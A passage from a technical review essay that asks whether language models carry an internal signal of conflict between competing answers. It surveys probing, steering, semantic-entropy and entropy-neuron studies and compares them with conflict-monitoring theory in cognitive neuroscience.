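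Zhao and colleagues also found that when the model followed the passage rather than its stored knowledge, the residual stream was more skewed between layers 20 and 30, meaning that a few of the numbers in the vector were much larger than the rest. They don't explain why. Skewness may help to predict an answer shortly before the model produces it, but it doesn't suit a conflict signal because it depends on which answer wins, and conflict should be high whenever the two answers are close.

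A probe may be able to predict the source of an answer even when the prompt and stored knowledge don't conflict. Brink and colleagues built a dataset from Wikipedia passages in which the model has only one source for the answer. They picked a name from each passage and tested whether the model could recall it unaided. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage, so that the model had to complete a sentence from memory. If it couldn't, they left the name in. Their probes distinguished the two cases in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with an F1 score of up to 0.96. (F1 combines how many cases a classifier finds with how often it is right, and 1 is perfect.) Classifiers given only the text scored 0.65 to 0.67.

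The probe also worked without retraining on conflict prompts from another research group, and it did better than the probe that group had trained on them. So when a probe predicts which source the model will use in a conflict, it may be using information that is present even without one. However, every answer from memory involved a name the model knew, and every answer from the passage involved one it had failed to recall, so the probe could partly be detecting whether the name is familiar.

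### Outdated code and retrieved documents

Programming is a natural place to look for conflicts because libraries change after a model's training ends. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters solve Python problems. They then presented each problem again with a statement that some function or operator in the model's solution no longer existed. All three models mostly kept using it.

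Probes did very well when Bae and colleagues trained and tested them on the same kind of task. They did much worse when trained on questions about capitals and Olympic winners and tested on code, with accuracy close to chance (50 percent) at most layers. The main exception was layers 18 to 21 of the largest model, where accuracy reached 80.65 percent. This is the best result from many layers in the best of three models, though the abstract presents it as the accuracy of conflict detection. Bae and colleagues conclude that the models don't strongly encode a general concept of conflict, although the larger ones show signs of it. Similarly, in the recordings from human patients, a decoder trained on one conflict task failed on the others.

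It is also unclear what these probes detect. The paper describes them as predicting which source the answer relies on, but the example counts in its appendix are for contradicting and true statements. On the questions about capitals, the 8B model gave its stored answer at least 95 percent of the time when the prompt contradicted it. A probe could therefore detect contradicting prompts almost perfectly on these questions, even though the model's choice of source varied too little for the probe to learn much about it.

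Retrieved documents are another common source of conflict, since many chatbots search for documents and add them to the prompt. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) presents ProbeRAG, a system meant to keep a model faithful to these documents. Its developers trained a small non-linear probe on MQuAKE, a dataset that pairs original facts with altered versions. Across three models, the probe's accuracy was about 96.5 to 98.4 percent on new MQuAKE examples and 79.6 to 88.8 percent on three other datasets.

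This probe takes one statement at a time, with no question attached. When a model processes "London is the capital of Poland", its activations may well mark the statement as false or unexpected. But the model hasn't been asked for the capital, so there is little reason to think that "London" and "Warsaw" are competing answers.

ProbeRAG then puts markers around the statements that the probe flags, and its developers fine-tuned the model to pay more attention to the marked text. On FaithEval, a benchmark of conflicting contexts, Llama 3.1 8B scored 74.4 out of 100 with the full system and 61.7 without the probe. The benefit depended on the probe's accuracy. The score was 65.7 with a weak probe that was right 56 percent of the time, and 60.3 with one that guessed at random.

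This comes close to a complete monitoring loop, but the developers supplied both the part that reads the signal and the part that acts on it, much as Pomerleau did for the network that steered a vehicle. The experiment gives no evidence that the original model has either part. The loop also favours the document whatever the current goal is, so it would make false information planted in the document more influential.

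### Passages that contradict each other

In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled 5,781 examples of six types of contradiction within the prompt, including misinformation, claims from different dates and news articles with opposing perspectives. Linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B separated conflicting from consistent prompts with an AUC above 0.85 for most types, usually in the middle and late layers.

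Yang and colleagues generally made a conflicting prompt consistent by removing the passages on one side of the disagreement. This makes the consistent prompts shorter, so a probe might succeed by detecting length or the number of passages. They also used this procedure on news articles that cover an event with different emphasis and framing but don't openly contradict each other, and the probe stayed near chance. This suggests that length is not the whole explanation, because a probe that relied only on the missing passages should have done well on these pairs too. It seems more likely that the probes detect open contradictions and miss those that a reader has to piece together from several passages.

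A model can handle a contradiction poorly even when researchers can easily decode a signal of it. Conflicts between claims from different dates were among the earliest to become decodable, yet Llama 3.1 8B answered only 19.5 percent of the questions about them correctly, partly because it was strongly biased towards whichever passage came first. Accuracy rose to 38.7 percent when Yang and colleagues shifted the activations towards the average of those produced by each passage on its own. This shift counteracts the effect of passage order and doesn't use the conflict signal.

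Some of these prompts contain no competing answers. In one, the question is what Peter Cusack is known for, with one passage about a musician and another about a rugby league player of the same name, so a good reply describes both men.

### Long reasoning about images

A contradiction in the input may never affect the model's reasoning, so *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between objective and effective conflict. An objective conflict exists whenever the sources disagree, while an effective conflict occurs only when the model relies on incompatible information at a particular reasoning step.

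Tang and colleagues studied three models that reason in writing about images, with 7 to 11 billion parameters, and collected more than 7,500 chains of reasoning. In each case two sources disagreed: the image and the text, the image and stored knowledge, or the text and stored knowledge. Effective conflicts appeared in 78 to 90 percent of the chains, depending on the model, but took up only 4 to 7 percent of the tokens. A linear probe detected them and identified their type with AUCs of 0.93 to 0.99 when the researchers used its highest score within each stretch of text. The probe was much less reliable on individual tokens, missing 46.6 percent of the conflict tokens. The signal was strongest around layer 20 in the two smaller models and layer 39 in the largest.

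The distinction is useful because effective conflict is much closer to what psychologists mean by conflict, but the measurement doesn't show that the probe detects it. An annotator model marked the passages of written reasoning that contained an effective conflict, and the probe learned to reproduce those marks. If the model being studied writes that the banana in the picture is blue although bananas are yellow, the annotator marks the sentence, and the probe may only be recognising that the model is writing a sentence of this kind.

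Tang and colleagues also used the probe to guide the output. Among the most likely next tokens, their program favoured those after which the probe predicted no conflict. In one of the smaller models, this cut the rate of effective conflict from 10 percent to 2 percent on prompts where image and text disagreed. A change in wording could lower that rate without resolving the conflict, but the guidance also reduced obvious errors by about 30 percent when it was set to favour the more reliable source. As with ProbeRAG, the researchers added the process that reads the signal.

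### Conflicts within memory

To study contradictions within stored knowledge, researchers can keep the prompt the same and change only what the model has learned. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, did this with four models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. They wrote biographies of 2,000 invented people and continued each model's training on them. Half of the people had two biographies that disagreed on one point, such as the university they attended. A second copy of each model received the same training without the contradicting biographies. Both copies then completed sentences such as "Niels Cavalli studies at University of".

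Pham and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer and calculated how widely the probability was spread over next tokens. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the spread narrowed in both copies through the middle of the network. From layer 40 on, it kept narrowing in the copy with consistent training but widened in the other as the competing university gained probability. The other three models showed the same pattern. Since the two copies received identical prompts, the difference must come from what they had learned. This is better evidence of competing answers than any of the probes provide. But the researchers calculated the spread from the answers themselves, so it isn't evidence of a separate signal that the model could use.

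The late onset matches what Fouilhé and colleagues saw in prompts about capital cities, where the two answers also separated late. It casts some doubt on the usual interpretation of the middle-layer probes. If answers compete mainly in the last layers, a probe that detects their competition should not do best at layer 14 of 32. The comparison is loose because it mixes different models and kinds of conflict. The logit lens is also less reliable in early layers and may miss competition there. Still, a simple explanation would be that the middle-layer probe responds to the passage rather than to competition between answers.

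Pham and colleagues then looked for the attention heads that determine which of the two conflicting answers the model gives. For each invented person, they identified the 30 heads that contributed most to each answer. Amplifying one answer's heads fivefold made the model switch to that answer in 84 to 99 percent of cases. With real facts, the same method switched the answer in 48 to 78 percent of cases.

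To test whether the same heads resolve conflicts in general, Pham and colleagues searched for heads that were among the top contributors for at least half of the people. They found between 5 and 27, depending on the model. Replacing the activity of these heads with activity from the consistently trained copy changed 5 to 52 percent of the answers about invented people and 3 to 29 percent of the answers about real facts. They conclude that there is probably no universal circuit for handling conflict. In their view, separate circuits retrieve the competing facts, and the circuit that the prompt activates more strongly determines the answer.

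They acknowledge that a more sensitive search could still find shared heads. Their method also started from heads that push the output towards one of the two answers, so it would have missed a head that measured the competition without favouring either side. The result is therefore evidence against a common mechanism that resolves conflicts, but much weaker evidence against one that detects them.

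### Steering between the two sources

If particular components favour the passage or stored knowledge, researchers can alter those components to change which one the model relies on. Early attempts targeted whole attention heads. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) reviews work that found "memory heads" and "context heads" in the later layers and shifted a model's reliance between the two sources by disabling some of these heads. But later research showed that the most influential heads serve both functions at once.

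Sparse autoencoders offer a finer tool. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at any time:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i z_i f_i.$$

Each $f_i$ is a fixed direction and $z_i$ is the strength of that feature, which is never negative. Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, built a steering method called SPARE on this idea. They gave a model contradicting passages and sorted the results by whether it followed the passage or its stored knowledge. They then selected the features whose strength was most informative about this choice. To steer a model towards stored knowledge, SPARE subtracts the features that go with following the passage and adds those that go with following memory:

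$$h' = h + \alpha\,(\text{added features} - \text{removed features}),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit.

Without steering, Llama 3 8B gave its stored answer to 26.6 percent of the NQSwap questions and the passage's answer to 42.7 percent. The rest of its replies matched neither. Steering towards stored knowledge raised the share of stored answers to 47.5 percent, and steering towards the passage raised the share of passage answers to 77.7 percent. The model evidently has both answers available in many cases, and a few features strongly influence which one it gives.

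But the features are not a conflict signal. Zhao and colleagues selected them using only prompts that contained a conflict, based on whether the model answered from the prompt or from its stored knowledge. Editing the features changes the strength of the two answers, which must be held constant when testing a conflict signal.

One of their measurements suggests that the conflict probe, too, may be tracking something other than competition. They edited layer 15 and then applied the probe that separates contradicting from matching prompts. Steering towards stored knowledge made it harder for the probe to identify the contradicting prompts, and steering towards the passage made it easier. The passage's answer was already the more common one, so tipping the balance further towards it should on average have reduced the conflict. The probe's signal went up instead, as one would expect if it reflects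 how much influence the passage has. (The edit also changes the activations in ways the probe never met in training, which makes this suggestive at best.)

Other results point to the same overlap. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) takes the average difference between a model's activations on prompts with and without a conflict, and adds a multiple of it to the residual stream. This changes how often the model gives its stored answer instead of the prompt's. Bae and colleagues manipulated the probe's signal more directly by steering along the direction their probe had learned, but this changed the source of the answer in only 0 to 23 percent of cases, depending on the model and the task.

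### What else the probe could be detecting

Suppose again that the passage says London is the capital of Poland. A probe that flags this prompt could be responding to the clash between the answers "London" and "Warsaw". It could also be responding to a statement that the model's activations represent as false, to a surprising word, or to text made awkward by replacing every mention of Warsaw. All of these occur together in the standard experiment, so we can't tell from high accuracy which of them the probe detects.

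Awkward text is the easiest alternative explanation to rule out. Researchers can train a classifier on the words alone and measure its accuracy, as Brink and colleagues did, although their dataset contained no conflicts. They can also make the two kinds of passage equally natural. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) used a language model to write documents supporting either the correct answer or a plausible wrong one, without telling it which was correct. That study examines whether models mention a conflict when they justify their answers, but the same documents would improve a probing experiment.

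A stricter control keeps the text fixed and varies the model's stored knowledge. Among these studies, only Pham and colleagues did this, for conflicts within memory. To test conflicts between the prompt and memory, researchers could give the same passage naming London as the capital of Poland to a model that has stored the correct answer and to one that hasn't. If the probe's score is the same for both, it reflects the text. If the score is lower for the model without the correct answer, the probe could be detecting either the conflict or how unexpected "London" is, since both should be lower in that model.

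Researchers could separate surprise from competition by keeping the false statement and changing the question. If the passage says that London is the capital of Poland and the question asks for Poland's currency, the statement is still false, but "London" and "Warsaw" no longer compete to be the answer. A probe that detects only competing answers should then find no conflict. None of the probing experiments above made this comparison. ProbeRAG's results give some reason to expect the signal to remain, since its probe works without a question.

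Contradiction also differs from falsehood. When a model's stored answer is wrong or out of date, a true passage contradicts it, so a probe for conflict should respond and a probe for objectively false statements should not. Irrelevant passages are another useful comparison, because they can lower a model's accuracy almost as much as contradicting ones. In *Beyond Black-Box Interventions*, irrelevant material lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 71 to 59 percent, and contradicting material lowered it to 56 percent.

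### Which of the five conditions the evidence supports

The evidence that the two answers compete within the model is fairly good. Steering can often make a model give either answer to the same question, and the models trained on contradictory information still assign some probability to both answers at the last layer.

The evidence for the second condition, a signal, is weaker than the probe scores suggest. The condition requires an internal state that tracks *how strong* the competition is, but these probes were trained to sort examples into categories. A better test would use only prompts that contradict the model's stored knowledge and check whether the probe's score rises as the probabilities of the two answers get closer.

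The experiments don't establish readout, adjustment or dependence in an unmodified model. ProbeRAG and the guided reasoning of Tang and colleagues show that a conflict signal can be useful once someone connects it to the model's output, but they don't show whether training alone ever creates that connection.

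## Entropy and uncertainty as measures of competition

Entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, is the usual measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. It measures competition more directly than a conflict probe does, and it works for any question, with or without a contradicting passage.

### Token entropy and semantic entropy

Token entropy describes how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, define it at position $t$ as

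$$H_t = -\sum_{j=1}^{V} p_{t,j}\,\log p_{t,j},$$

where $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $p_{t,j}$ is the probability of the $j$-th one. If one token has all the probability, the entropy is 0. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. Two equally likely tokens give 1 bit, four give 2 bits, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.47 bits.

Entropy measures the uncertainty in the whole next-token distribution, before a program picks a token from it. Surprise depends on which token comes next, and equals $-\log p$ for that token. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) treats the two as separate quantities to look for in a model's hidden states (the residual-stream vectors at each layer). Surprise and conflict are hard to tell apart in studies of the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC), but in a language model they can be calculated separately. If two tokens have probabilities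 of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is low, but the surprise is 3.3 bits if the program picks the unlikely one. If the two tokens are equally likely, the entropy is higher, but the surprise is 1 bit whichever token comes next.

A bigger problem is that different tokens can express the same answer. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) point out in *Semantic Entropy Probes* that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all mean the same thing. Suppose a model gives these three answers and "France's capital is Paris" with a probability of 25 percent each. The first token is equally likely to be "Paris", "It", "The" or "France", so its entropy is 2 bits, although the model always names the same city.

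Semantic entropy removes this variation by grouping answers with the same meaning:

$$H_{\text{SE}} = -\sum_{k} P(C_k)\,\log P(C_k).$$

Each $C_k$ is a group of answers that share a meaning, and $P(C_k)$ is the total probability of its answers. The Paris example has one group with a probability of 1, so the semantic entropy is 0.

Suppose a second model always begins with "The capital of Poland is" and then continues with "Warsaw" half the time and "London" the other half. Its token entropy is 0 at the first token and 1 bit at the name of the city, and its semantic entropy is also 1 bit. A researcher who looked only at the first token would wrongly find competition in the first model and miss it in the second.

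No one can list every answer a model might write, so researchers estimate semantic entropy from samples, typically ten per question. A second language model compares the answers in pairs, and two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. Each group's share of the samples serves as its probability. If six answers are Warsaw and four are London, the estimate is 0.97 bits.

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed et al., 2025) found that ten samples usually underestimate semantic entropy compared with a hundred, mainly because they miss rare answers. An answer with a probability of 5 percent is missing from ten samples about 60 percent of the time. The paper corrects for this with a method ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't seen yet. If $n$ samples contain $k$ meanings, of which $f$ occur only once, one simple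 estimate of the true number of meanings is $kn/(n-f)$. For example, ten samples with four meanings, two of them seen once, give an estimate of five.

Psychologists have also measured competition by counting answers. In an experiment that Botvinick and colleagues describe, Thompson-Schill and others recorded which verbs people produced for each noun, then divided the frequency of the most common verb by that of the second most common. The ACC was more active for nouns with a low ratio, where no verb clearly dominated. None of these verbs was wrong, and semantic entropy can likewise be high simply because a question has many good answers. One of McCabe and colleagues' datasets includes questions with hundreds. The conflict theory also counts this as competition if the alternatives are active together, but closer attention to the instructions would not settle the choice, since the instructions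 permit all of them.

### Predicting semantic entropy from hidden states

Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as writing one, so Kossen and colleagues tested whether a linear probe could predict semantic entropy from a single hidden state. They had a model write its most likely answer to each question and saved the hidden states. They then sampled ten more answers, calculated their semantic entropy and labelled it high or low. They trained the probe to predict this label, which they could do without knowing the correct answers.

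The probes used the hidden state at either the last token of the question, before the model has written anything, or the last token of the answer. With short answers from four models on four sets of questions, the probes at the end of the answer reached AUCs between 0.7 and 0.95, and those at the end of the question did only slightly worse. Before the model writes any answers, then, its hidden state already carries information about how much they will vary.

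For short answers, this is less surprising than it sounds, because the model calculates the probabilities of the first token from that same position, and the first token of a short answer often determines its meaning. The results for full sentences are stronger evidence, because a sentence often begins with a word like "The" that doesn't determine its meaning. The probes also worked for full sentences in Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, and they more often did best in the middle layers. Kossen and colleagues suggest that layers near the end mainly help predict the next token, which may only concern grammar.

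Probes trained on Llama 2 7B score very high on one set of biomedical questions, even in early layers. Kossen and colleagues think this is because many of the questions ask for a yes or a no. Answers to such questions have few possible meanings, so a probe can do well by recognising the type of question.

They also changed how widely the answers varied while keeping the question the same, by giving Llama 2 7B trivia questions with and without a passage from which the answer was easy to find. The passage raised accuracy from 26 to 78 percent and lowered the average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimated probability of high entropy, which clustered around 0.9 without the passage, also fell, even though its training data contained no such passages. A probe that only responded to helpful text could behave the same way, but it is hard to see how it would have learned to do so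 from that data.

Another possibility is that the probe detects difficult questions. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, sampled answers from a small Qwen model to questions that a dataset labels easy, medium or hard. The three levels overlapped heavily in how many different meanings the sampled answers had, while probes on the hidden states predicted semantic entropy well. So the probes didn't simply reproduce the dataset's difficulty labels, although they could still reflect how familiar the model is with a topic.

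The method extends to programming, where two programs can look different but do the same thing. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) groups a model's programs by their behaviour and trains probes on the resulting entropy, again before and after the model writes its solution.

### How entropy differs from conflict

Entropy depends only on how evenly the probability is divided. Energy, the measure in the 2001 simulations, multiplies the activations of incompatible responses, so it also depends on how strongly each response is active. Suppose two responses inhibit each other with a weight of −1. To calculate the entropy, we first divide each activation by their total so that they add up to 1.

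| Activations | Normalised | Entropy (bits) | Energy | Entropy × average activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.23 |

The first two rows have the same entropy, but the energy is 81 times higher when both responses are strong. Entropy and energy can also rank two cases in opposite order, since two weak responses have more entropy but less energy than a strong and a weak one. Berlyne's measure, in the last column, ranks all three cases in the same order as energy does.

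The difference comes from the normalising and much less from the formulas. Suppose we calculate energy from probabilities instead, counting each pair once with a weight of −1. Since the probabilities add up to 1,

$$1 = \Bigl(\sum_i p_i\Bigr)^2 = \sum_i p_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} p_i p_j,$$

and therefore

$$E = \sum_{i<j} p_i p_j = \frac{1-\sum_i p_i^2}{2}.$$

The sum $\sum p_i^2$ is the chance that two independent samples give the same answer, so the energy is half the chance that they differ. Like entropy, it is 0 when one answer has all the probability and greatest when all answers are equally likely. But as the number of equally likely answers grows, energy approaches 0.5 while entropy keeps rising. Normalising discards the absolute strength of the responses.

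This loss matters because a model's answers can vary for two different reasons. It may have strong support for both "Warsaw" and "London", or it may have no good candidate and guess. Kossen and colleagues give the example of a model that hasn't learned the capital of France and answers Naples, Rome and Berlin. Three equally frequent guesses have a semantic entropy of 1.58 bits, while a model divided evenly between two strongly supported answers has only 1 bit. If conflict depends on the strength of support, the model with two strongly supported answers has more conflict despite its lower entropy.

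The networks in the 2001 simulations supply activations but not probabilities. Language models do supply probabilities, but it isn't obvious which internal quantity should count as the strength of "Warsaw". The combined probability of the leading answers can partly substitute for that quantity. If "Warsaw" and "London" have 45 percent each, both are strong compared with everything else in the vocabulary. If they have 5 percent each and hundreds of other tokens share the rest, the token entropy is much higher even though both cities are weaker.

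A measure of probabilities can also be a measure of conflict. Botvinick and colleagues accepted the activity of the strongest output as a measure of conflict in networks whose outputs can be interpreted as the probabilities of different categories. A low maximum indicates conflict because no category is clearly more probable than the rest. This measure is even simpler than entropy and also ignores absolute strength. Entropy is therefore an acceptable measure of competition when researchers have other evidence that the model strongly supports more than one answer, as in the steering experiments with contradicting passages.

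### Forking tokens in written reasoning

Token entropy varies widely within a reasoning model's written solution. Wang, Yu and colleagues had Qwen3-8B solve problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and collected over a million tokens. About half had an entropy below 0.01, and 20 percent were above 0.672. If the paper uses natural logarithms, as is usual in this research, 0.672 corresponds to two possible tokens with probabilities of about 60 and 40 percent.

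The tokens with the lowest average entropy were mostly word endings and fragments of code or formulas. Those with the highest included "wait", "however", "suppose" and "since", which often begin a new step. Wang, Yu and colleagues called the high-entropy tokens forking tokens, because the choice of token seemed to determine which way the reasoning went.

They tested this by changing the temperature, the number by which the model divides its scores before converting them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the distribution flatter, and one below 1 makes it more peaked. Lowering the temperature only at forking tokens reduced the model's accuracy on the AIME problems more than lowering it only at the other tokens. Raising it at forking tokens worked much better than raising it at the other tokens, where a higher temperature could make the model write nonsense. So variation at forking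 tokens helps, or at least does little harm.

A token can have high entropy without marking a choice between two lines of reasoning. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) identified planning tokens by their function. They collected phrases of three to five words that occur across many solutions, such as "let's try a different approach", and counted every token in them as planning. Most planning tokens had high entropy, but fewer than 10 percent of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Many of the others reflected different ways to phrase or calculate the same thing.

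Planning tokens are rare, so the figure of 10 percent is compatible with many of them having high entropy. Wang, Xu and colleagues counted the top 30 percent of tokens by entropy as high-entropy. If planning tokens made up 4 percent of the text and 60 percent of them had high entropy, they would account for only 8 percent of the high-entropy tokens, but that would still be twice their share of the whole text. The list of phrases also can't include every word at which a solution changes direction. The result does, however, rule out treating high entropy on its own as a sign of a strategic choice.

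Training also affects which tokens become forks. In *Reasoning Pattern Matters* by Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), models judged whether two numbers in a company's financial reports referred to the same fact. Models trained first on worked explanations and then with rewards for correct answers had forking tokens that mostly concerned the task, while models trained only with rewards tended to fork at generic connecting words such as "but" and "because".

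A researcher could separate real choices from variations in wording by stopping the model at a high-entropy token, forcing each of the leading candidates in turn, and sampling many completions from each. If "so" and "thus" lead to the same mix of final answers, the entropy at that position concerned wording. If one candidate mostly leads to 12 and the other to 15, the two tokens belong to competing answers. In an intermediate case, an algebraic and a geometric solution compete as next steps but reach the same result. Since only one token can follow at each position, all possible next tokens are trivially incompatible, so a claim about conflict is useful only if it specifies whether the competition is between words, steps or answers.

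### Training algorithms and other outside readers

Wang, Yu and colleagues also used entropy to improve training. In the reinforcement learning they studied, a model writes several solutions to each problem and a program checks the final answers. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens of correct solutions more likely and those of incorrect solutions less likely. The researchers restricted this adjustment to the 20 percent of tokens with the highest entropy. Qwen3-32B scored 7.7 points higher on the 2024 AIME problems and 11.0 points higher on the 2025 problems than it did after training on all tokens. Training on only the other 80 percent gave much worse results.

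Here entropy influences what happens next, as conflict does in the 2001 simulations. But the training algorithm calculates the entropy and uses it to select which tokens to learn from, while the reward determines whether each token becomes more or less likely. This loop stops when training ends. Training also left most of the forks in place. In a 14-billion-parameter model, over 86 percent of the highest-entropy positions were the same before and after.

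Giving a model a general incentive to keep its token entropy high can hurt its performance. When Wang, Xu and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B, its score on a mathematics test fell from 77.6 to 57.4. When they instead strengthened the learning signal for planning tokens, the model scored 80.2. They attribute the lower score with the general incentive to the large number of routine tokens, where more variety only adds words.

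Other methods use entropy while a trained model is running. *ConfLayers* (2026) uses it to decide which layers to skip when drafting text. Each layer gets a confidence score, which is 1 minus the ratio of its entropy to the maximum possible entropy. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) combines an entropy score with a probe that predicts whether the answer will be correct, so that a system can decline to answer when an error is likely. The probe helps because a model can give the same wrong answer every time, in which case its entropy is 0 and a monitor would detect no competition.

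When several models work together, uncertainty often disappears when one passes its result to the next. Shi and colleagues call this confidence laundering. For example, a model that chose one search query over another by a narrow margin sends only the query, which looks as definite as any other. In their experiments, the receiving models were less overconfident when they also got a signal of the sender's uncertainty.

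Less information is lost within a single model. After the model has written "London", its attention heads can still draw on the hidden states from earlier positions, including the one from which a probe can predict semantic entropy. These probing experiments don't test whether any later step uses that information.

### Entropy neurons

Some parts of a model adjust its entropy. A neuron in a feed-forward block calculates a number from the residual stream, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result back to the stream. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in the last layer that add unusually large vectors but have little direct effect on any token's score. Earlier researchers had named these entropy neurons. Training penalises large weights, so the vectors would probably have shrunk if they did nothing useful.

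Entropy neurons work indirectly. A matrix turns the residual stream into scores, and certain directions in the stream barely affect the result. In GPT-2 Small, an early model from OpenAI, about a dozen of the 768 dimensions are like this, and entropy neurons write almost exclusively to them. But just before the conversion, a step called LayerNorm rescales the whole vector to a standard size, so the more an entropy neuron adds in these directions, the more LayerNorm shrinks everything else.

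For example, suppose the part of the vector that affects the scores has a length of 3, and entropy neurons add a part of length 4 at right angles to it. The total length is now 5, so after rescaling, the part that affects the scores is three-fifths as large as it would have been. A 2-point lead for "Paris" over "New York" therefore shrinks to 1.2. With only these two tokens, the probability of "Paris" falls from 88 to 77 percent and the entropy rises from 0.53 to 0.78 bits. "Paris" still ranks first, and the effect is the same as raising the temperature.

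Stolfo and colleagues confirmed this by fixing each neuron at its average activation and measuring how much the model's predictions changed, with LayerNorm either free to respond or held constant. Holding LayerNorm constant removed much of the effect of six entropy neurons but made no significant difference for a hundred randomly chosen neurons. A follow-up, *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), tested the mechanism in GPT-2 Medium. Removing the three strongest entropy neurons lowered the entropy by over 3 percent but changed the loss, the standard measure of prediction error, by only 0.1 percent. In a version of the model without LayerNorm, removing the same neurons had almost no effect on the loss.

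The neurons seem to act as a hedge. One of them in GPT-2 Small slightly lowers the model's confidence in correct predictions, which makes its probabilities a little less accurate. But it also prevents very large errors when the model gives a wrong token high probability. Stolfo and colleagues also found token frequency neurons, which change confidence by moving the output probabilities closer to or further from each token's frequency in ordinary text.

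The most detailed experiment suggests that this kind of hedging is not conflict monitoring, which would make the neurons more active when two answers were close. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small a passage of 100 tokens followed by an exact copy. During the copy, the model predicts each token with great confidence because attention heads called induction heads find the earlier occurrence of the current token and repeat what came after it. The strongest entropy neuron was more active during the copy, when there was little competition left. Holding its activity at the earlier level reduced the entropy by up to 70 percent. When they disabled three induction heads, the neuron's activity fell almost to where it had been on the first 100 tokens. The neuron appears to respond to copying and to counteract the overconfidence that copying produces.

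This could still matter for conflicts between a prompt and stored knowledge, since a model that answers "New York" to the question about France is copying from the prompt. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) studied such conflicts in several models and found that entropy neurons suppress copying from the prompt, and that removing them significantly changes what the models write. This is compatible with the finding that the neurons rarely change which token ranks highest. When two answers have nearly equal scores, a small change can reverse their order, and a program that samples tokens will pick the second answer more often when the distribution is flatter.

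To find out whether the neurons respond to the conflict or to the copying, one could compare a passage that says the capital of France is New York with one that says it is Paris. The model can copy the answer from either passage, but only the first contradicts its stored answer. If the neurons are equally active for both, they respond to copying. Greater activity for the New York passage would be the first good reason to connect them with competition.

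### Entropy and the five conditions

Semantic entropy is reasonable evidence of competition when a model's samples are split between a few high-probability answers, but when the samples are spread across many answers, a lack of knowledge explains the entropy equally well.

For the second condition, a signal, the entropy probes are more convincing than the conflict probes. Their labels come from the model's own answers, and their scores fell when a helpful passage made those answers more consistent. They also seem to detect something other than the competing answers themselves. The competing answers may be Warsaw and London for one question and two chemical elements for another, yet a single linear probe works for both, so it can't simply be adding up the support for particular answers. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) similarly distinguishes first-order confidence, which comes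 from the same signals that produce the decision, from second-order confidence, which involves distinct though correlated signals. Entropy calculated from the output is first-order by definition, but the hidden state that predicts it might not be, although that state could represent whether the model knows the topic instead of how closely its answers compete.

Entropy is mostly read by training algorithms and other programs rather than by the model itself. Entropy neurons are the exception, because they affect every token's score through LayerNorm. But no experiment has yet shown that they respond to competition between answers.

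Entropy neurons also don't make the kind of adjustment the theory describes. In the flanker simulation, conflict narrows attention to the central letter, which strengthens the relevant response over the distracting one. An entropy neuron shrinks all the differences between scores, whichever answer is right. Removing one changes the model's confidence, a causal result that most probing studies lack. But the fifth condition, dependence, would be met only if disturbing a signal of competition weakened the model's control over which answer wins.

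## Whether a model acts on its internal conflict

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues looked most directly for a model that responds to its own conflict, as a test of a proposed indicator of consciousness. They measured how strongly a model represented two incompatible answers while it reasoned, then checked whether it followed instructions for resolving conflicts more closely when both were strongly represented.

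### Decoding answers from hidden states

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 4B questions with a false answer in the prompt, like the one about France. The models reasoned in writing before answering, and the researchers saved the hidden states at every step. To find out which answers a state carried, they used Patchscopes, a technique that has the model translate its own hidden states into text. They ran the model separately on the phrase "Sure, I'll tell you about x", replaced the internal vector for "x" with the saved state, and let the model continue. They repeated this with the state inserted at several layers, and counted it as carrying "Paris" if any continuation mentioned the city by any of its names.

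At each position in the reasoning, $\phi$ is the share of layers whose states carry a given answer. If 12 of 20 layers carry "Paris", its $\phi$ is 0.6. An answer's belief dominance is its average $\phi$ over the whole reasoning. "Belief" here means a represented concept that can guide the answer, whether or not the model treats it as true. A continuation such as "not Paris" would therefore count toward "Paris", although such negations made up only 0.23 percent of almost ten million continuations.

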